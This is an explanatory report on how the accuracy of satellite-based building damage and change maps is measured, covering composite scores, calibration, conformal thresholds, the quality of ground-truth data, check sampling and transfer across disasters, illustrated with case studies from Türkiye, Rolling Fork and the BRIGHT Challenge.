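Competitions usually need a single winner, so they combine several results into one number. The xView2 competition gave 30% of the weight to the F1 score for finding buildings and 70% to a damage score, which was the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four damage classes. A model that scores 0.90 for finding buildings and 0.70 for grading damage gets 0.76 overall. A model that scores 0.55 and 0.85 also gets 0.76, although it is much worse at finding buildings and better at grading damage.

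Cioppa and colleagues raise several objections to this practice, some of them mathematical. A score has to meet certain conditions to rank models consistently. F1 and IoU meet them, but an average such as mean IoU generally doesn't. Some other scores meet them only if the prevalence of change is fixed, and nobody can ensure that for the next disaster. Scores in the middle of the scale also mean little by themselves.

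The choice of positive class can also change the F1 score. Suppose Model A maps a city where 80% of the buildings are damaged. Its F1 is 0.94 if "damaged" is the positive class but 0.81 if "intact" is. Researchers normally choose the rarer class, which here would be "intact".

A ranking of methods may also not hold on new data. In a contest on detecting illegal waste dumping, every method did acceptably on the test set, but on the separate challenge set only one beat random guessing in overall accuracy, and none beat it in F1.

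Cioppa and colleagues also think a single score harms research, because developers tune their models to it and the models become alike. They cite an earthquake damage challenge, scored by F1, with results so close that the organisers recognised the top four entries.

They suggest instead ranking models by several scores, for several uses, and letting the map's users decide which errors matter. They propose the Tile, a square chart where each point is a different score. Scores further right give more weight to correct marks relative to correct non-marks, and scores higher up give more weight to misses relative to false alarms. Precision, recall and specificity are at three of the corners, overall accuracy is in the centre, and F1 is halfway up the right-hand edge. Developers can then show which model ranks first at each point.

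In the city example, Model B ranks first on precision and Model A ranks first on recall. When the two measures are combined, Model A ranks first once a miss counts about 1.7 times as much as a false alarm. A rescue service would probably give misses a weight well above that, but a permit office with two inspectors might not. F1 weights the two errors equally, so using it would lead both to choose Model B.

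The multi-score approach is better for choosing between models, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. Model A ranks first for the rescue service, but its precision in the city is 15%. The values of precision and recall matter for deciding whether a model is good enough, even when they are in the middle of the scale, as long as the prevalence is reported with them.

### Moving the threshold

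The rarer change is, the more false alarms a lower threshold adds for each extra change it finds. Suppose lowering the threshold raises Model A's recall by 5 percentage points and reduces its specificity by 2 points. In the city, this finds 50 more changed buildings and adds 1,980 false alarms. In the district, it finds 2,000 more damaged buildings and adds only 1,200 false alarms. A threshold that suits the worst-hit district can therefore produce too many false alarms in its outskirts, where damage is rarer. The best threshold also depends on how harmful missed changes and false alarms are.

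Checking the marked buildings against new evidence can raise precision much more than it lowers recall. Suppose a reviewer checks the city's 5,850 marked buildings with the same recall and specificity as the model, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. The reviewer keeps 810 of the 900 correct marks and about 248 of the 4,950 false alarms. Precision rises from 15% to 77%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. The gain will be smaller if the reviewer looks at the same image, because a shadow that caused a false alarm may also mislead the reviewer.

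### What a score of 0.7 means

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. Among 1,000 buildings with a calibrated damage score of 0.7, about 700 are damaged. Many scores on damage maps can't be read this way. The example house's damage fraction of 0.60 is a share of pixels, not a 60% chance that the house is damaged.

Calibration is different from accuracy. If 1% of a city's buildings have changed, a model that gives every building a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the changed ones. Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a score of 0.7 is calibrated for a district where 40% of buildings are damaged, the same score corresponds to about a 3% probability of damage in a district where 1% are damaged, even if damaged buildings look the same in both districts and so do intact ones.

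Expected calibration error is a common measure of how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Software sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a model's average confidence in one bin is 90% but only 70% of its predictions there are correct, that bin's gap is 0.2.

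Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked 152 papers on large general-purpose models for satellite imagery and found that none reported a calibration measure. They then tested 16 image models, some trained on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs. The models were well calibrated when they classified clean images from four datasets into categories such as land use, with average calibration errors of 0.03 to 0.04. Simulated cloud at the third of five severity levels reduced average accuracy from 84% to 34% and made nearly all the models overconfident, with calibration error rising above 0.2 for all but one.

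The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw outputs by one number chosen using labelled examples. The researchers chose it using clean images, as a mapping team would have to if it had no labelled images of the new event. Under the same level of cloud, the correction barely changed the average error of the satellite-trained models, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions, which a team might send to an analyst, barely improved accuracy under heavy corruption because the models were often confident when they were wrong.

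These tests used artificial cloud, noise and blur, and none of them involved mapping change or damage. They still give good reason not to treat a damage score as a probability until someone has checked the scores on images from the event.

Scores calibrated on satellite labels estimate only the chance that an analyst would see damage in the image. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025), which compares damage labels from drones and satellites, argues that researchers should instead build calibrated models that give correct bounds on the damage at ground level.

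### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts a model's output so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit. The developer sets aside labelled examples, measures the model's errors on them, and uses those errors to widen the model's ranges or move its threshold. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) applies the method to satellite maps of poverty. The original model's 90% ranges were not guaranteed to contain the true wealth level 90% of the time, so the method widened every range by a margin calculated from the set-aside examples. The new guarantee holds on average across neighbourhoods, but not for any particular one.

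The method can also limit false alarms. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it to shrink the marked area in an image until, with a chosen probability, the remaining false positives make up no more than a set fraction of the original marked area. All these guarantees require the set-aside examples and the new images to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have been drawn at random from the same collection. Images of a new disaster can easily violate this condition.

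Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on radar flood maps in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*. They held out each of ten flood events in turn and used images from the other events to choose the highest threshold that would keep the average share of missed water at or below 10%. The labels included permanent water.

For eight events, the procedure chose a threshold of zero, which produces a useless map that misses no water because it marks the whole area as flooded. The ratio of wrongly marked land to true water then depends only on how much of the area is water. It was about 3 in the Mekong event, where water covered 24% of the mapped area, and more than 20 in the United States event, where water covered 5%. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the same model had reached an IoU of 0.86 in the Mekong event and 0.55 in the United States. In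 the other two events, Somalia and Nigeria (which had only four images), the threshold was just above zero and the maps missed 17% and 20% of the water, well over the limit.

Labelling some images from the new flood and resetting the threshold on them rarely helped. The method adds a safety margin for small samples, so with 10 local images, the threshold must miss no more than 1% of the water on average to meet the 10% limit. With 50 images, it can miss up to 8.2%. In the main tests with 10 images, only about 1% of trials produced a threshold above zero that also kept misses within the limit. With 20 images and a slightly different set of events, 8% did.

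With 50 images, 24 of 30 trials succeeded for Paraguay and none for India or the United States. Even in Paraguay, the typical map marked 26% of the area as water, although water covered only about 8% of the event's mapped area. Nisfer and colleagues changed only the threshold, not the model's scores. If a model gives some flooded pixels almost the same score as dry land, no threshold can separate them.

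## Ground truth and how maps are checked against it

Precision, recall and the scores built on them compare a map with reference data, the labels used as the correct answers. *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data* (2019) points out that people usually assume these labels are free of errors when they check a map, although even a few errors can change the result a lot.

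Errors in the reference data can severely distort a map's measured accuracy when change is rare. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 buildings have changed. The reference labelers find all 100 but also wrongly label 1% of the unchanged buildings as changed, so their data contain 199 changed buildings. A flawless map would mark only the 100 real ones, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

Ground truth is reference data gathered by inspection on the ground. Researchers often use the term more loosely to include labels that someone has read from a satellite image, so a map scored "against ground truth" may not have been checked on site.

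### Four kinds of reference data

The table ranks reference data for checking a damage map, from weakest to strongest.

| Reference data | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Labels read from the same image | The model misjudged something a person can see | Damage that the image doesn't show, and mistakes that reader and model share |
| Labels read from a sharper image | Also damage too small or too blurred for the first image | Damage inside a building or under an intact roof |
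| Official records | Also damage that is invisible from above | Outdated entries, wrong addresses, buildings missing from the register |
| Field inspection made for the check | Also errors in the official records | Misjudgements by inspectors, and damage in rooms or buildings they couldn't enter |

Most damage models are trained and tested on labels that people made by looking at images. *Now you see it, Now you don't* lists 11 public datasets of overhead disaster images, all labeled this way. One exception outside that list is the dataset described in *Learning from Multimodal and Multitemporal Earth Observation Data for Building Damage Mapping* (2020), whose labels come from field surveys for three disasters, including the 2011 Tohoku tsunami, and from images for several others.

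Disaster teams also tend to check their maps against labels made from the imagery, because they have nothing better in the first days. In HASTE, an analyst can label a sample of buildings by looking at the image. Robinson and colleagues state that, without field data, the resulting precision and recall measure agreement with an expert's reading of the scene. If the labels are faulty, high agreement only means that the model has reproduced the labellers' bias, according to *There Are No Data Like More Data* (2023), a review of satellite image datasets.

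Sharper images show more, but people can still misread them. After Hurricane Laura, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted drone images instead of ground inspections. People mislabelled the damage, which led to the demolition of repairable houses, according to a National Academies study cited in *Now you see it, Now you don't*.

Official records often come from field inspections, so their damage classes can reflect details that satellite images don't show. California's fire agency, CAL FIRE, inspected buildings after the 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and classed a building as destroyed if more than half of it was damaged. *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* (2026) used 12,081 of these records and excluded another 56 because the buildings were inaccessible. But officials collect records for their own purposes. A register may identify a building by its address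 instead of its outline, or list a damage class that the owner has since disputed. In city planning, a permit register shows what the city approved, which may differ from what the owner built.

Even careful field inspections can mislead if the inspected buildings are unrepresentative. After the August 2021 earthquake in Haiti, a team collected damage data door to door and from street-level images. The share of buildings it recorded as damaged differed starkly from the share in satellite data. *A Bayesian Approach for Earthquake Impact Modelling* (2024) offers two possible explanations, which the damage rates alone can't distinguish: the team may have chosen unrepresentative buildings, or the satellite data may have under-reported damage.

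The ranking matters less for maps of new construction. A new house is usually visible from above, so a person with a sharp image from each date can label it fairly reliably. For land cover maps, labeling by experts who know the region and use very sharp images is generally considered the gold standard. The same method misses some damage.

### How image labels can overstate recall

Suppose an earthquake damages 1,000 buildings. People reading a satellite image see the damage to 700 of them and label the other 300 as undamaged. A model finds 630 of the 700 and none of the 300. Its reported recall, measured against the readers' labels, is 90% (630 ÷ 700), but its true recall is 63% (630 ÷ 1,000).

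In general,

true recall = (share of damage that readers see × recall on that damage) + (share they miss × recall on the rest)

If the model learns to match the readers' labels perfectly, reported recall reaches 100% but true recall only 70%.

Correct marks can also count as errors when a map is checked against image labels. Suppose this model also marks 70 undamaged buildings, so its precision is 90%. A second model makes the same marks but adds 60 of the 300 hidden damaged buildings, inferring them from shortened shadows and damage to neighboring buildings. Its true recall is 69% and its true precision 91%, both better than the first model's. Against the image labels, however, the 60 extra buildings count as false alarms. Its recall is still 90% but its precision is only 83%, so a developer who relied on these scores would choose the worse model.

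The 70% in this example is invented. The real share depends on the image, the disaster and how severe damage must be to count.

### Drone and satellite labels for the same buildings

*Now you see it, Now you don't* compares damage labels from drone and satellite images of 15,814 buildings, taken after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% of the buildings were in areas hit by Ian. Labellers used the same building outlines and xBD's damage levels for both kinds of image, and those working on the satellite images never saw the drone images. Each pixel covered a width of at least 30 centimetres on the ground in the satellite images and 2 to 5 centimetres in the drone images.

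The drone and satellite labels differed for 29% of the buildings. This is a minimum, because many buildings appeared in several satellite images and the researchers used a matching satellite label whenever there was one. When they instead used the label from the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone flight, 32% of the labels differed.

Two satellite labels for the same building differed in only 7.4% of pairs, so the researchers conclude that inconsistency among satellite labels can't explain the gap. The 7.4% is probably too low, though, because a committee had reviewed all the satellite views of each building side by side.

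The satellite labels under-reported damage compared with the drone labels, and most of the difference was in partial damage. The drone labels included more than twice as many cases of "major damage" but about the same number of destroyed buildings. This fits the earlier finding that satellites show collapse fairly reliably and partial damage poorly.

The study had no field labels, so when the drone and satellite labels differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. The drone label is probably right more often because the image is sharper, but neither image shows how far water got inside a house. The 29% is therefore how often the two labels disagree, not the share of damage that satellite labels miss.

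The paper also questions the value of a 10% gain in a model's agreement with image labels, because the gain is smaller than the 29% disagreement between the two sources. This goes too far, because a gain that came from recognising destroyed buildings better could help rescuers even if the labels differ greatly on minor damage.

### How stable the labels are

Labels can change a lot even when people read the same image. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) followed the labels in a disaster dataset through two rounds of review. Most of the 187 labellers were high-school students who had about seven minutes of instruction and then a supervised session. They spent a median of less than two seconds on each building outline in the satellite images. A single reviewer then checked each image tile, and a committee reviewed the labels again.

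The committee's final labels differed from 37% of the original satellite labels. The committee changed 21% of the satellite labels even after the single reviewer's check, compared with 7% of the drone labels. The sharper drone images may explain part of this difference, but the two sets also covered different disasters and had mostly different labellers.

These are rates of revision, and the committee could also have been wrong. They are still a reason for caution about datasets with lighter checks. According to Manzini and colleagues, all xBD labels were checked for obvious errors, but experts reviewed only a random 4%. The 21% figure can't be applied directly to xBD because its labellers and procedures were different.

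Cioppa and colleagues write that debris near an intact house can make it look damaged, and that an image taken at an angle can lead an analyst to assign the damage to the wrong building.

Image labels can be much better when the people making them have good images and a simple question. *The 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake building damage dataset* (Vescovo, Adriano and colleagues, 2025) classifies 140,208 buildings in Japan as survived or destroyed. The labels are based on aerial photographs taken from directly above and, for about 16% of the buildings, oblique photographs that showed the sides. The oblique photographs were especially useful where buildings had collapsed straight down. For a subset of buildings that independent teams had photographed on the ground, the labels had an average F1 of 0.94. This supports using image labels to find destroyed buildings, but the score doesn't measure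 how well they identify partial damage, because the two-class scale counts a house with a badly damaged roof as "survived".

### The 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye

In a study from the UK's Earthquake Engineering Field Investigation Team (EEFIT), Voelker, Milillo and colleagues (2024) compared satellite damage maps with each other and with two sources from the ground. The study, *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes*, shows how much the choice of reference data can matter.

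The first ground source was the Turkish environment ministry's damage records for about 1.3 million buildings in 11 provinces. The second was EEFIT's survey of 330 structures in March 2023, which used the EMS-98 damage grades. The satellite data included Copernicus analysts' readings at 49,116 points in 20 cities and a Microsoft AI map that gave the percentage of each building footprint that was damaged. The team also used two radar damage proxy maps, with 30-metre and 7-metre pixels, and a model that classified buildings as standing or collapsed from very high-resolution radar images.

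The researchers calculated how strongly the damage values in each pair of sources rose and fell together. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Sources compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Copernicus analysts and official records | 0.65 |
| Microsoft AI and Copernicus analysts | 0.62 |
| 30-metre radar map and Copernicus analysts | 0.31 |
| Microsoft AI and official records | 0.29 |
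| 30-metre radar map and official records | 0.28 |

All the other correlations were below 0.2. The AI map agreed far better with the Copernicus data, which came from people reading satellite images, than with the official records, so a check against the Copernicus data alone would have made it look much more accurate. Some of the gap may exist because each comparison covered a different set of buildings, and because the AI map measured the damaged share of a building's footprint while the official records gave a damage class.

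EEFIT's engineers and the AI map gave different results for one building in Antakya. The engineers gave it grade 4, "very heavy damage", because its sides were badly damaged. It scored 0% on the AI map, which was based on a satellite image that showed mainly the roof.

Voelker and colleagues also reduced the damage classes to two, collapsed and standing. The Copernicus analysts then agreed with the official records on 96.1% of buildings but missed 50.3% of those recorded as collapsed. As in the earlier city example, accuracy was high because few buildings, at most about 7.8%, were recorded as collapsed. A map showing every building as standing would therefore have been at least 92% accurate.

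The analysts may not have missed half of the buildings that really collapsed. The researchers warn that the official data may have been preliminary. The version they used dated from 20 February, two weeks after the earthquakes, and the ministry had been changing some buildings' damage classes, presumably after residents objected. The definitions also differed, since a building that the ministry listed as "needs demolition" counted as standing in this comparison, while Copernicus analysts may have called it "destroyed".

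The radar model's results resemble the invented example of the town. The model missed only 3.7% of the buildings that Copernicus analysts labelled as destroyed, but 23.0% of those that the ministry recorded as collapsed. It learned partly from Copernicus labels, so the first figure partly measures how well it imitates them. It also raised many false alarms, and its overall accuracy was 74.3% against the Copernicus labels and 58.7% against the ministry's records.

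The two ground sources agreed on whether a building had collapsed in only 76.5% of cases, so a map that matched EEFIT's survey perfectly would have scored 76.5% against the ministry's records for the same buildings. The satellite readings' 96.1% doesn't show that they were more reliable than the engineers, because EEFIT had looked for places with a wide range of damage, where agreement is harder to reach than in a city where nearly everything is standing. On a subset of 206 buildings that the researchers matched by photograph, the two ground sources agreed with each other more closely than any other pair in the comparison.

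### Rolling Fork, Mississippi

Few studies have checked an automated damage map against inspections on the ground. *Now you see it, Now you don't* identifies only two. The smaller covers 172 buildings damaged by the 2020 explosion in Beirut, and the larger followed a tornado that struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, on 24 March 2023.

*Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft mapped Rolling Fork from a satellite image taken the next day. The team labelled 153 examples, trained a model on them and gave the American Red Cross damage scores for 1,347 buildings on 26 March. Over the following weeks, trained Red Cross workers used FEMA's damage classes to assess homes across the state, including 909 addresses in the town.

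To match addresses to building footprints, the researchers then converted each address to a map point and assigned it to the nearest footprint within 20 metres. Some points landed on roads, and sometimes several fell on the same building. The method matched 830 of the 909 addresses. A 20-metre radius can easily include a neighbour's house, so some of the apparent errors may be matching errors.

A building counted as marked if the model labelled any part of its footprint as damaged. The table compares these marks with three versions of the reference data.

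| Reference data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels for 250 randomly chosen buildings | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Red Cross, "major damage" or "destroyed" | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Red Cross, "destroyed" only | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Recall was higher against the field data than against the image labels, the opposite of the result in the invented town. The likely reason is that the two comparisons defined damage differently. Someone reading the image might label a house with a few missing roof panels as damaged, but the Red Cross comparison counted only the two most severe classes. The samples also contained different buildings. Checking a map against field data can therefore raise its score as well as lower it, and a recall figure means little without the definition of damage used.

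Recall also differed greatly between the two severe classes. Of every 100 marked addresses, about 86 were severely damaged, of which about 84 were destroyed and only about two had major damage. The recall figures imply that there were about 108 severely damaged addresses in total for every 100 marked, of which about 93 were destroyed and 14 had major damage. The map marked about 90% of the destroyed buildings but only about 15% of those with major damage. Rounding makes the second figure uncertain, but it is probably between 10% and 20%. The overall recall of 0.80 is high mainly because most of the severely damaged buildings had been destroyed. Recall could be much lower in a town with more partial damage.

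### Drawing a valid check sample

A check covers only some of the buildings, so its result depends on how people choose them. The chosen buildings should be a probability sample, in which every building has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The Rolling Fork addresses were not a probability sample, because the Red Cross had chosen them for its relief work.

The simplest probability sample gives every building the same chance of selection, but it works poorly when change is rare. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the city's 100,000 buildings had changed, so a simple random sample of 1,000 buildings would contain only about ten that had changed, too few for a useful estimate of recall. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, therefore advise choosing the sample size for the rare changed class instead of for the whole map.

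A better method is to divide the buildings into strata, groups that are sampled separately. Here the strata would be the 5,850 marked buildings and the 94,150 unmarked ones. If inspectors check 500 marked buildings, they should find about 77 that have changed. That gives a precision of 15%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Estimating recall takes far more work because only 100 of the 94,150 unmarked buildings have changed. A sample of 500 unmarked buildings would contain no misses about 59% of the time, and the inspectors might then report a recall of 100%. But finding no misses among 500 is also compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean 565 missed buildings and a recall of 61%. With a sample of 5,000, inspectors would expect to find about five misses, and their estimate of recall would usually be between 83% and 98%.

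Extra strata can reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose 10,000 unmarked buildings scored just below the threshold or stand in fast-growing districts, and this group contains 80 of the 100 misses. Checking 1,000 of them would find about eight misses. The remaining 84,150 unmarked buildings still need some checks, since nobody knows beforehand how few misses they contain. Each checked building is then weighted by the number of buildings in its stratum divided by the number checked there. The same weights can produce a corrected total of changed buildings.

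The reference data must also show which buildings are undamaged. Copernicus analysts usually place points only on buildings they consider destroyed, damaged or possibly damaged. Cioppa and colleagues warn that a place with no label may have an intact building or no building, or may never have been examined. Anyone using such a map as reference data needs to know exactly which area the analysts examined.

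Inspectors often save time by checking whole streets, but neighbouring buildings tend to have similar damage and similar map errors. Suppose they check 100 buildings in each of five neighbourhoods. If the correlation between the errors of two buildings in the same neighbourhood is 0.05, the sample gives about as much information as 84 buildings scattered at random:

500 ÷ [1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05] ≈ 84

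Spreading the 500 checks over 50 neighbourhoods, with ten buildings in each, would raise this to about 345.

People who label the sample should not see the map's label first. In Manzini and colleagues' study, the committee mostly changed labels that the first reviewer had left alone. When the reviewer did change a satellite label, the committee kept the new one 77% of the time. This suggests that reviewers tend to accept a label already in front of them.

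*How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023) followed this practice. At least two people labelled each randomly chosen point without knowing the map's class, and the researchers reported standard errors. They used only the points on which all the labellers agreed. This makes the reference data more consistent, but it probably also makes the maps look more accurate, because the points people disagree about are likely to be difficult for a model too. Researchers checking a damage map could keep the disputed buildings and report the map's score under each possible label.

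The map and the reference data must also refer to the same building. If one reference label in ten belonged to the house next door, and each building's condition were unrelated to its neighbour's, a flawless map would have a measured precision and recall of about 94% in a district where 40% of the buildings are damaged. In a city where 1% have changed, both would be about 90%. Voelker and colleagues reduced this problem for their 206 buildings by matching details such as roofs, windows, trees and flagpoles in field photographs and street-level images to satellite images. In Noto, Vescovo and colleagues found that many official building footprints, especially in rural areas, did not match the buildings visible before the earthquake, and they had to redraw them.

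The satellite image and the ground inspection should also be as close in date as possible. If an aftershock destroys a house after the image but before the inspection, the map will appear to have missed the damage. Repairs made in that interval can make a correct mark look like a false alarm. In Noto, tarpaulins on damaged roofs appeared in some aerial photographs but not in others taken on a different day.

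Inspecting thousands of buildings on the ground is often too expensive, but a small field sample can be used to estimate how much damage readers of the images miss. In the invented town of 10,000 buildings, readers labelled 700 as damaged and 9,300 as undamaged. If inspectors visit a random 300 of the 9,300, they should find about ten with hidden damage. That implies about 300 hidden cases in the town, with a 95% range of roughly 110 to 490. Assuming the 700 damage labels were correct, the readers would have seen between 59% and 86% of all the damage. The model's true recall would be between 53% and 77%, well below the reported 90%.

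## Whether accuracy carries over to a new place or event

A check sample shows how accurate a map is in the town the sample came from. Another town may have different roofs, and another disaster may damage them differently. This kind of difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it has to map is called distribution shift. Emergency services face it in almost every new disaster because their models were trained on past ones, and a city faces it when it buys a model that a vendor trained elsewhere.

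### What can differ

Differences in roof materials are the clearest example of why accuracy may not carry over. Suppose a model is trained on images of a town with red-tiled roofs, where an earthquake shook tiles loose and left grey gaps. Grey is a useful sign of damage there. In a city of flat concrete roofs, intact roofs are also grey, so the model may mark whole streets as damaged.

Building density matters because, where houses stand wall to wall, rubble from one lands on the next, and a model trained on detached houses has had no examples of this. Season changes the length of shadows and how much of each roof is hidden by trees. Images from different satellites vary in colour and sharpness, so a 12-metre house may be 40 pixels long in one image and 24 in another. An angled view can also show whole façades. At 30 degrees from the vertical, the side of a 15-metre-high block fills a strip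 nearly 9 metres wide, which a model trained on overhead images could easily misclassify as debris.

Damage also looks different from one type of disaster to another. A fire leaves ash where a house stood, a hurricane may strip the roof covering and leave the walls standing, and a flood may leave every roof intact. A model trained only on fires has not learned to recognize a flooded house.

A new place or event usually differs in several of these ways at once. The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, a damage-mapping competition, tested models on a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica, both from 2025. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report about 70 buildings per image tile in California and 19 in Jamaica in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*. In California 65% of the buildings were destroyed, while in Jamaica 55% were damaged but still standing. The sensor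 and the season also differed.

### Four common benchmarks

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are public sets of labelled images with a portion reserved for testing. Two of the four benchmarks below cover disaster damage, and the other two cover construction.

| Benchmark | What the labels show | Images | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| xBD | Four damage levels, 19 disasters | Optical before and after, about 0.5 m per pixel | 11,034 image pairs, about 425,000 buildings |
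| BRIGHT | Intact, damaged or destroyed, 14 disasters | Optical before, radar after, finer than 1 m per pixel | About 385,000 buildings |
| LEVIR-CD | Changed or unchanged | Google Earth images from two dates, 0.5 m per pixel | 637 image pairs |
| WHU-CD | Changed or unchanged | Aerial images from two dates | One image pair, 32,507 by 15,354 pixels |

Dietrich and colleagues, in their study of the Copernicus satellites, count about 425,000 buildings in xBD, while Robinson and colleagues give more than 850,000. The larger figure is almost exactly double, probably because each building is counted in both the earlier and the later image.

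WHU-CD consists of a single pair of images, so its training and test portions come from the same place and the same two dates.

### Why a random split flatters a model

To test a model, researchers keep some of the labelled images out of training. The simplest way is to cut each scene into square tiles and pick the test tiles at random. If 80% of the tiles go into training, a test tile with eight neighbours has on average more than six of them in the training set. Houses on either side of a tile's edge may have the same builder and roof colour, be lit from the same angle, and have been hit by the same storm. The test then measures how well the model fills gaps in an area it was trained on.

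A model can do well on such a test without learning anything about damage. Suppose a dataset has 100 tiles from each of two towns, and a storm damaged buildings in 80 tiles of the first town and 5 of the second. A model that recognises only the town can label every tile in the first damaged and every tile in the second undamaged. It would get 175 of the 200 tiles right, with a recall of 94%, but would have no basis for classifying tiles from a third town.

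Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*, scored each test tile in two real datasets by the share of damaged training tiles from the same disaster, without using any image. The area under the ROC curve was 0.82 on xBD and 0.72 on BRIGHT. This doesn't prove that image models take the same shortcut, but doing so would raise their scores when tiles are split randomly between training and testing.

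xBD's usual split has this weakness. Its training and test tiles come at random from the same ten disasters, and the other nine disasters serve only for training. *Beyond Static Semantics* (2026), a paper on a newer damage model, accordingly describes the split as a test of standard benchmark performance and not of strict transfer between disasters.

Many papers used a randomly split version of the WHU-CD dataset in which about 85% of the test set was also in the training set, because of a bug in the software that prepared that version.

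Holding out a whole disaster from the training data is a fairer test, and researchers can vary its difficulty. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) holds out the Santa Rosa wildfire but keeps other wildfires in the training data. It also holds out the Joplin tornado along with every other tornado, so the type of disaster is new to the model too.

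### A plain network against newer designs

Corley, Robinson and Ortiz (2024) brought the bug in WHU-CD to wider notice in *A Change Detection Reality Check*. To find out whether years of new network designs had improved change detection, they compared newer designs with U-Net, a 2015 design that condenses an image to find broad patterns and then expands it again to label every pixel.

On LEVIR-CD, the best version of U-Net reached an F1 of 90.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for the best newer design. On WHU-CD, the researchers retrained three newer designs on the original split, ten times each with different random starting values. U-Net averaged 81.9, ahead of TinyCD at 78.5, ChangeFormer at 75.7 and BIT at 72.7.

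Scores also depended heavily on luck. BIT's best run scored 77.7, five points above its average, which is much larger than the 1.3-point gap between U-Net and the best newer design on LEVIR-CD. A paper that reports a single good run can therefore make a new design look like an improvement when it isn't.

The comparison was not perfectly even, because all the models used training settings borrowed from BIT, which may have suited some better than others, and the LEVIR-CD scores for the newer designs came from their own papers. It dates from 2024, so it doesn't cover designs published since. More fundamentally, each model was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the scores don't show which would work best in another city. Tests on disasters left out of the training data come closer to answering that, and a plain network has again done well in them.

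### Held-out disasters at 10-metre resolution

Dietrich and colleagues built xBD-S12 by matching xBD's labels with free Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images. It has 10,315 image pairs from 16 disasters and leaves out xBD's three tornadoes, which struck before the satellites were launched. At 10 metres per pixel, a house covers a pixel or so, and the researchers merged the three levels of damage into one.

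Dietrich and colleagues trained each model twice, once on the usual split of the xBD dataset and once on a split that held out five whole disasters for testing. ChangeMamba, a recent and complex design, had the best overall score on the usual split, 0.80, but scored only 0.66 on the held-out disasters. A U-Net that first found the buildings and then classified their damage went from 0.76 to 0.71. The test disasters differed between the two splits, so part of each drop may reflect harder images. Harder images can't explain why the U-Net scored higher than ChangeMamba on the held-out disasters, because both models were tested on the same images. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that ChangeMamba had memorised features of particular places and events.

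The table gives the U-Net's damage score for each disaster. This score is the harmonic mean of its F1 scores for intact buildings and for damaged buildings. A dash means the disaster was not in that test set.

| Disaster | Usual split | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Rosa wildfire | 0.956 | 0.833 |
| Hurricane Florence | 0.913 | – |
| Southern California fire | 0.855 | – |
| Palu tsunami | 0.834 | – |
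| Hurricane Harvey | 0.806 | – |
| Guatemala volcano | 0.665 | 0.830 |
| Midwest flooding | 0.647 | – |
| Hurricane Matthew | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| Hurricane Michael | 0.609 | – |
| Mexico earthquake | 0.000 | – |
| Nepal flooding | – | 0.690 |
| Sunda tsunami | – | 0.249 |

The model's damage score was 0.799 over all the held-out disasters together, but only 0.249 for the Sunda tsunami. An agency planning for the next disaster needs to know how much the score varies between disasters as well as the overall score.

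Accuracy carries over best for wildfires, probably because burnt districts are large and change colour sharply. The volcano's higher score on the held-out split is an accident of sampling, because its usual test set has only five tiles, all difficult, with small buildings at the edge of lava flows.

The zero for the Mexico earthquake has a different cause from the other low scores. The training data included other tiles from the same earthquake, so the event was not new to the model, and it found the buildings well. But the damage was limited to a few small buildings scattered through dense, mostly intact blocks. Even people couldn't see it at 10 metres per pixel, so more training data can't fix the problem, though a sharper image might.

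Radar helped more when the model was tested on disasters it had not seen in training. Adding Sentinel-1 radar to Sentinel-2 optical images raised the overall score by 0.033 on the split with held-out disasters, but by only 0.005 on the usual split. One explanation is that a model tested on familiar disasters can rely on their particular colours, so radar adds little.

### The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge

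The BRIGHT Challenge tested the same thing with much sharper images and many more competitors. Teams received an optical image taken before each disaster and a radar image taken after it, and had to outline every building and assign it a damage class. The first phase ranked them on hidden tiles from the training disasters. In the second, 46 teams mapped damage from the California wildfire and the Jamaica hurricane, neither of which was in the training data.

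The ranking used mean average precision. Average precision summarises a model's precision across all levels of recall, and the challenge averaged it over the three damage classes and over increasingly strict requirements for outline accuracy. The score is harsh because a building with the right class but an inaccurate outline can count as an error. A score of 0.18 therefore doesn't mean that the model got 18% of the buildings right.

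The leader of the first phase scored 0.513 on the familiar disasters but only 0.069 on the new ones, where the final winner scored 0.182. Every team ranked in both phases did worse in the second, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35. A model's first-phase rank was therefore a weak guide to how well it would do in Jamaica.

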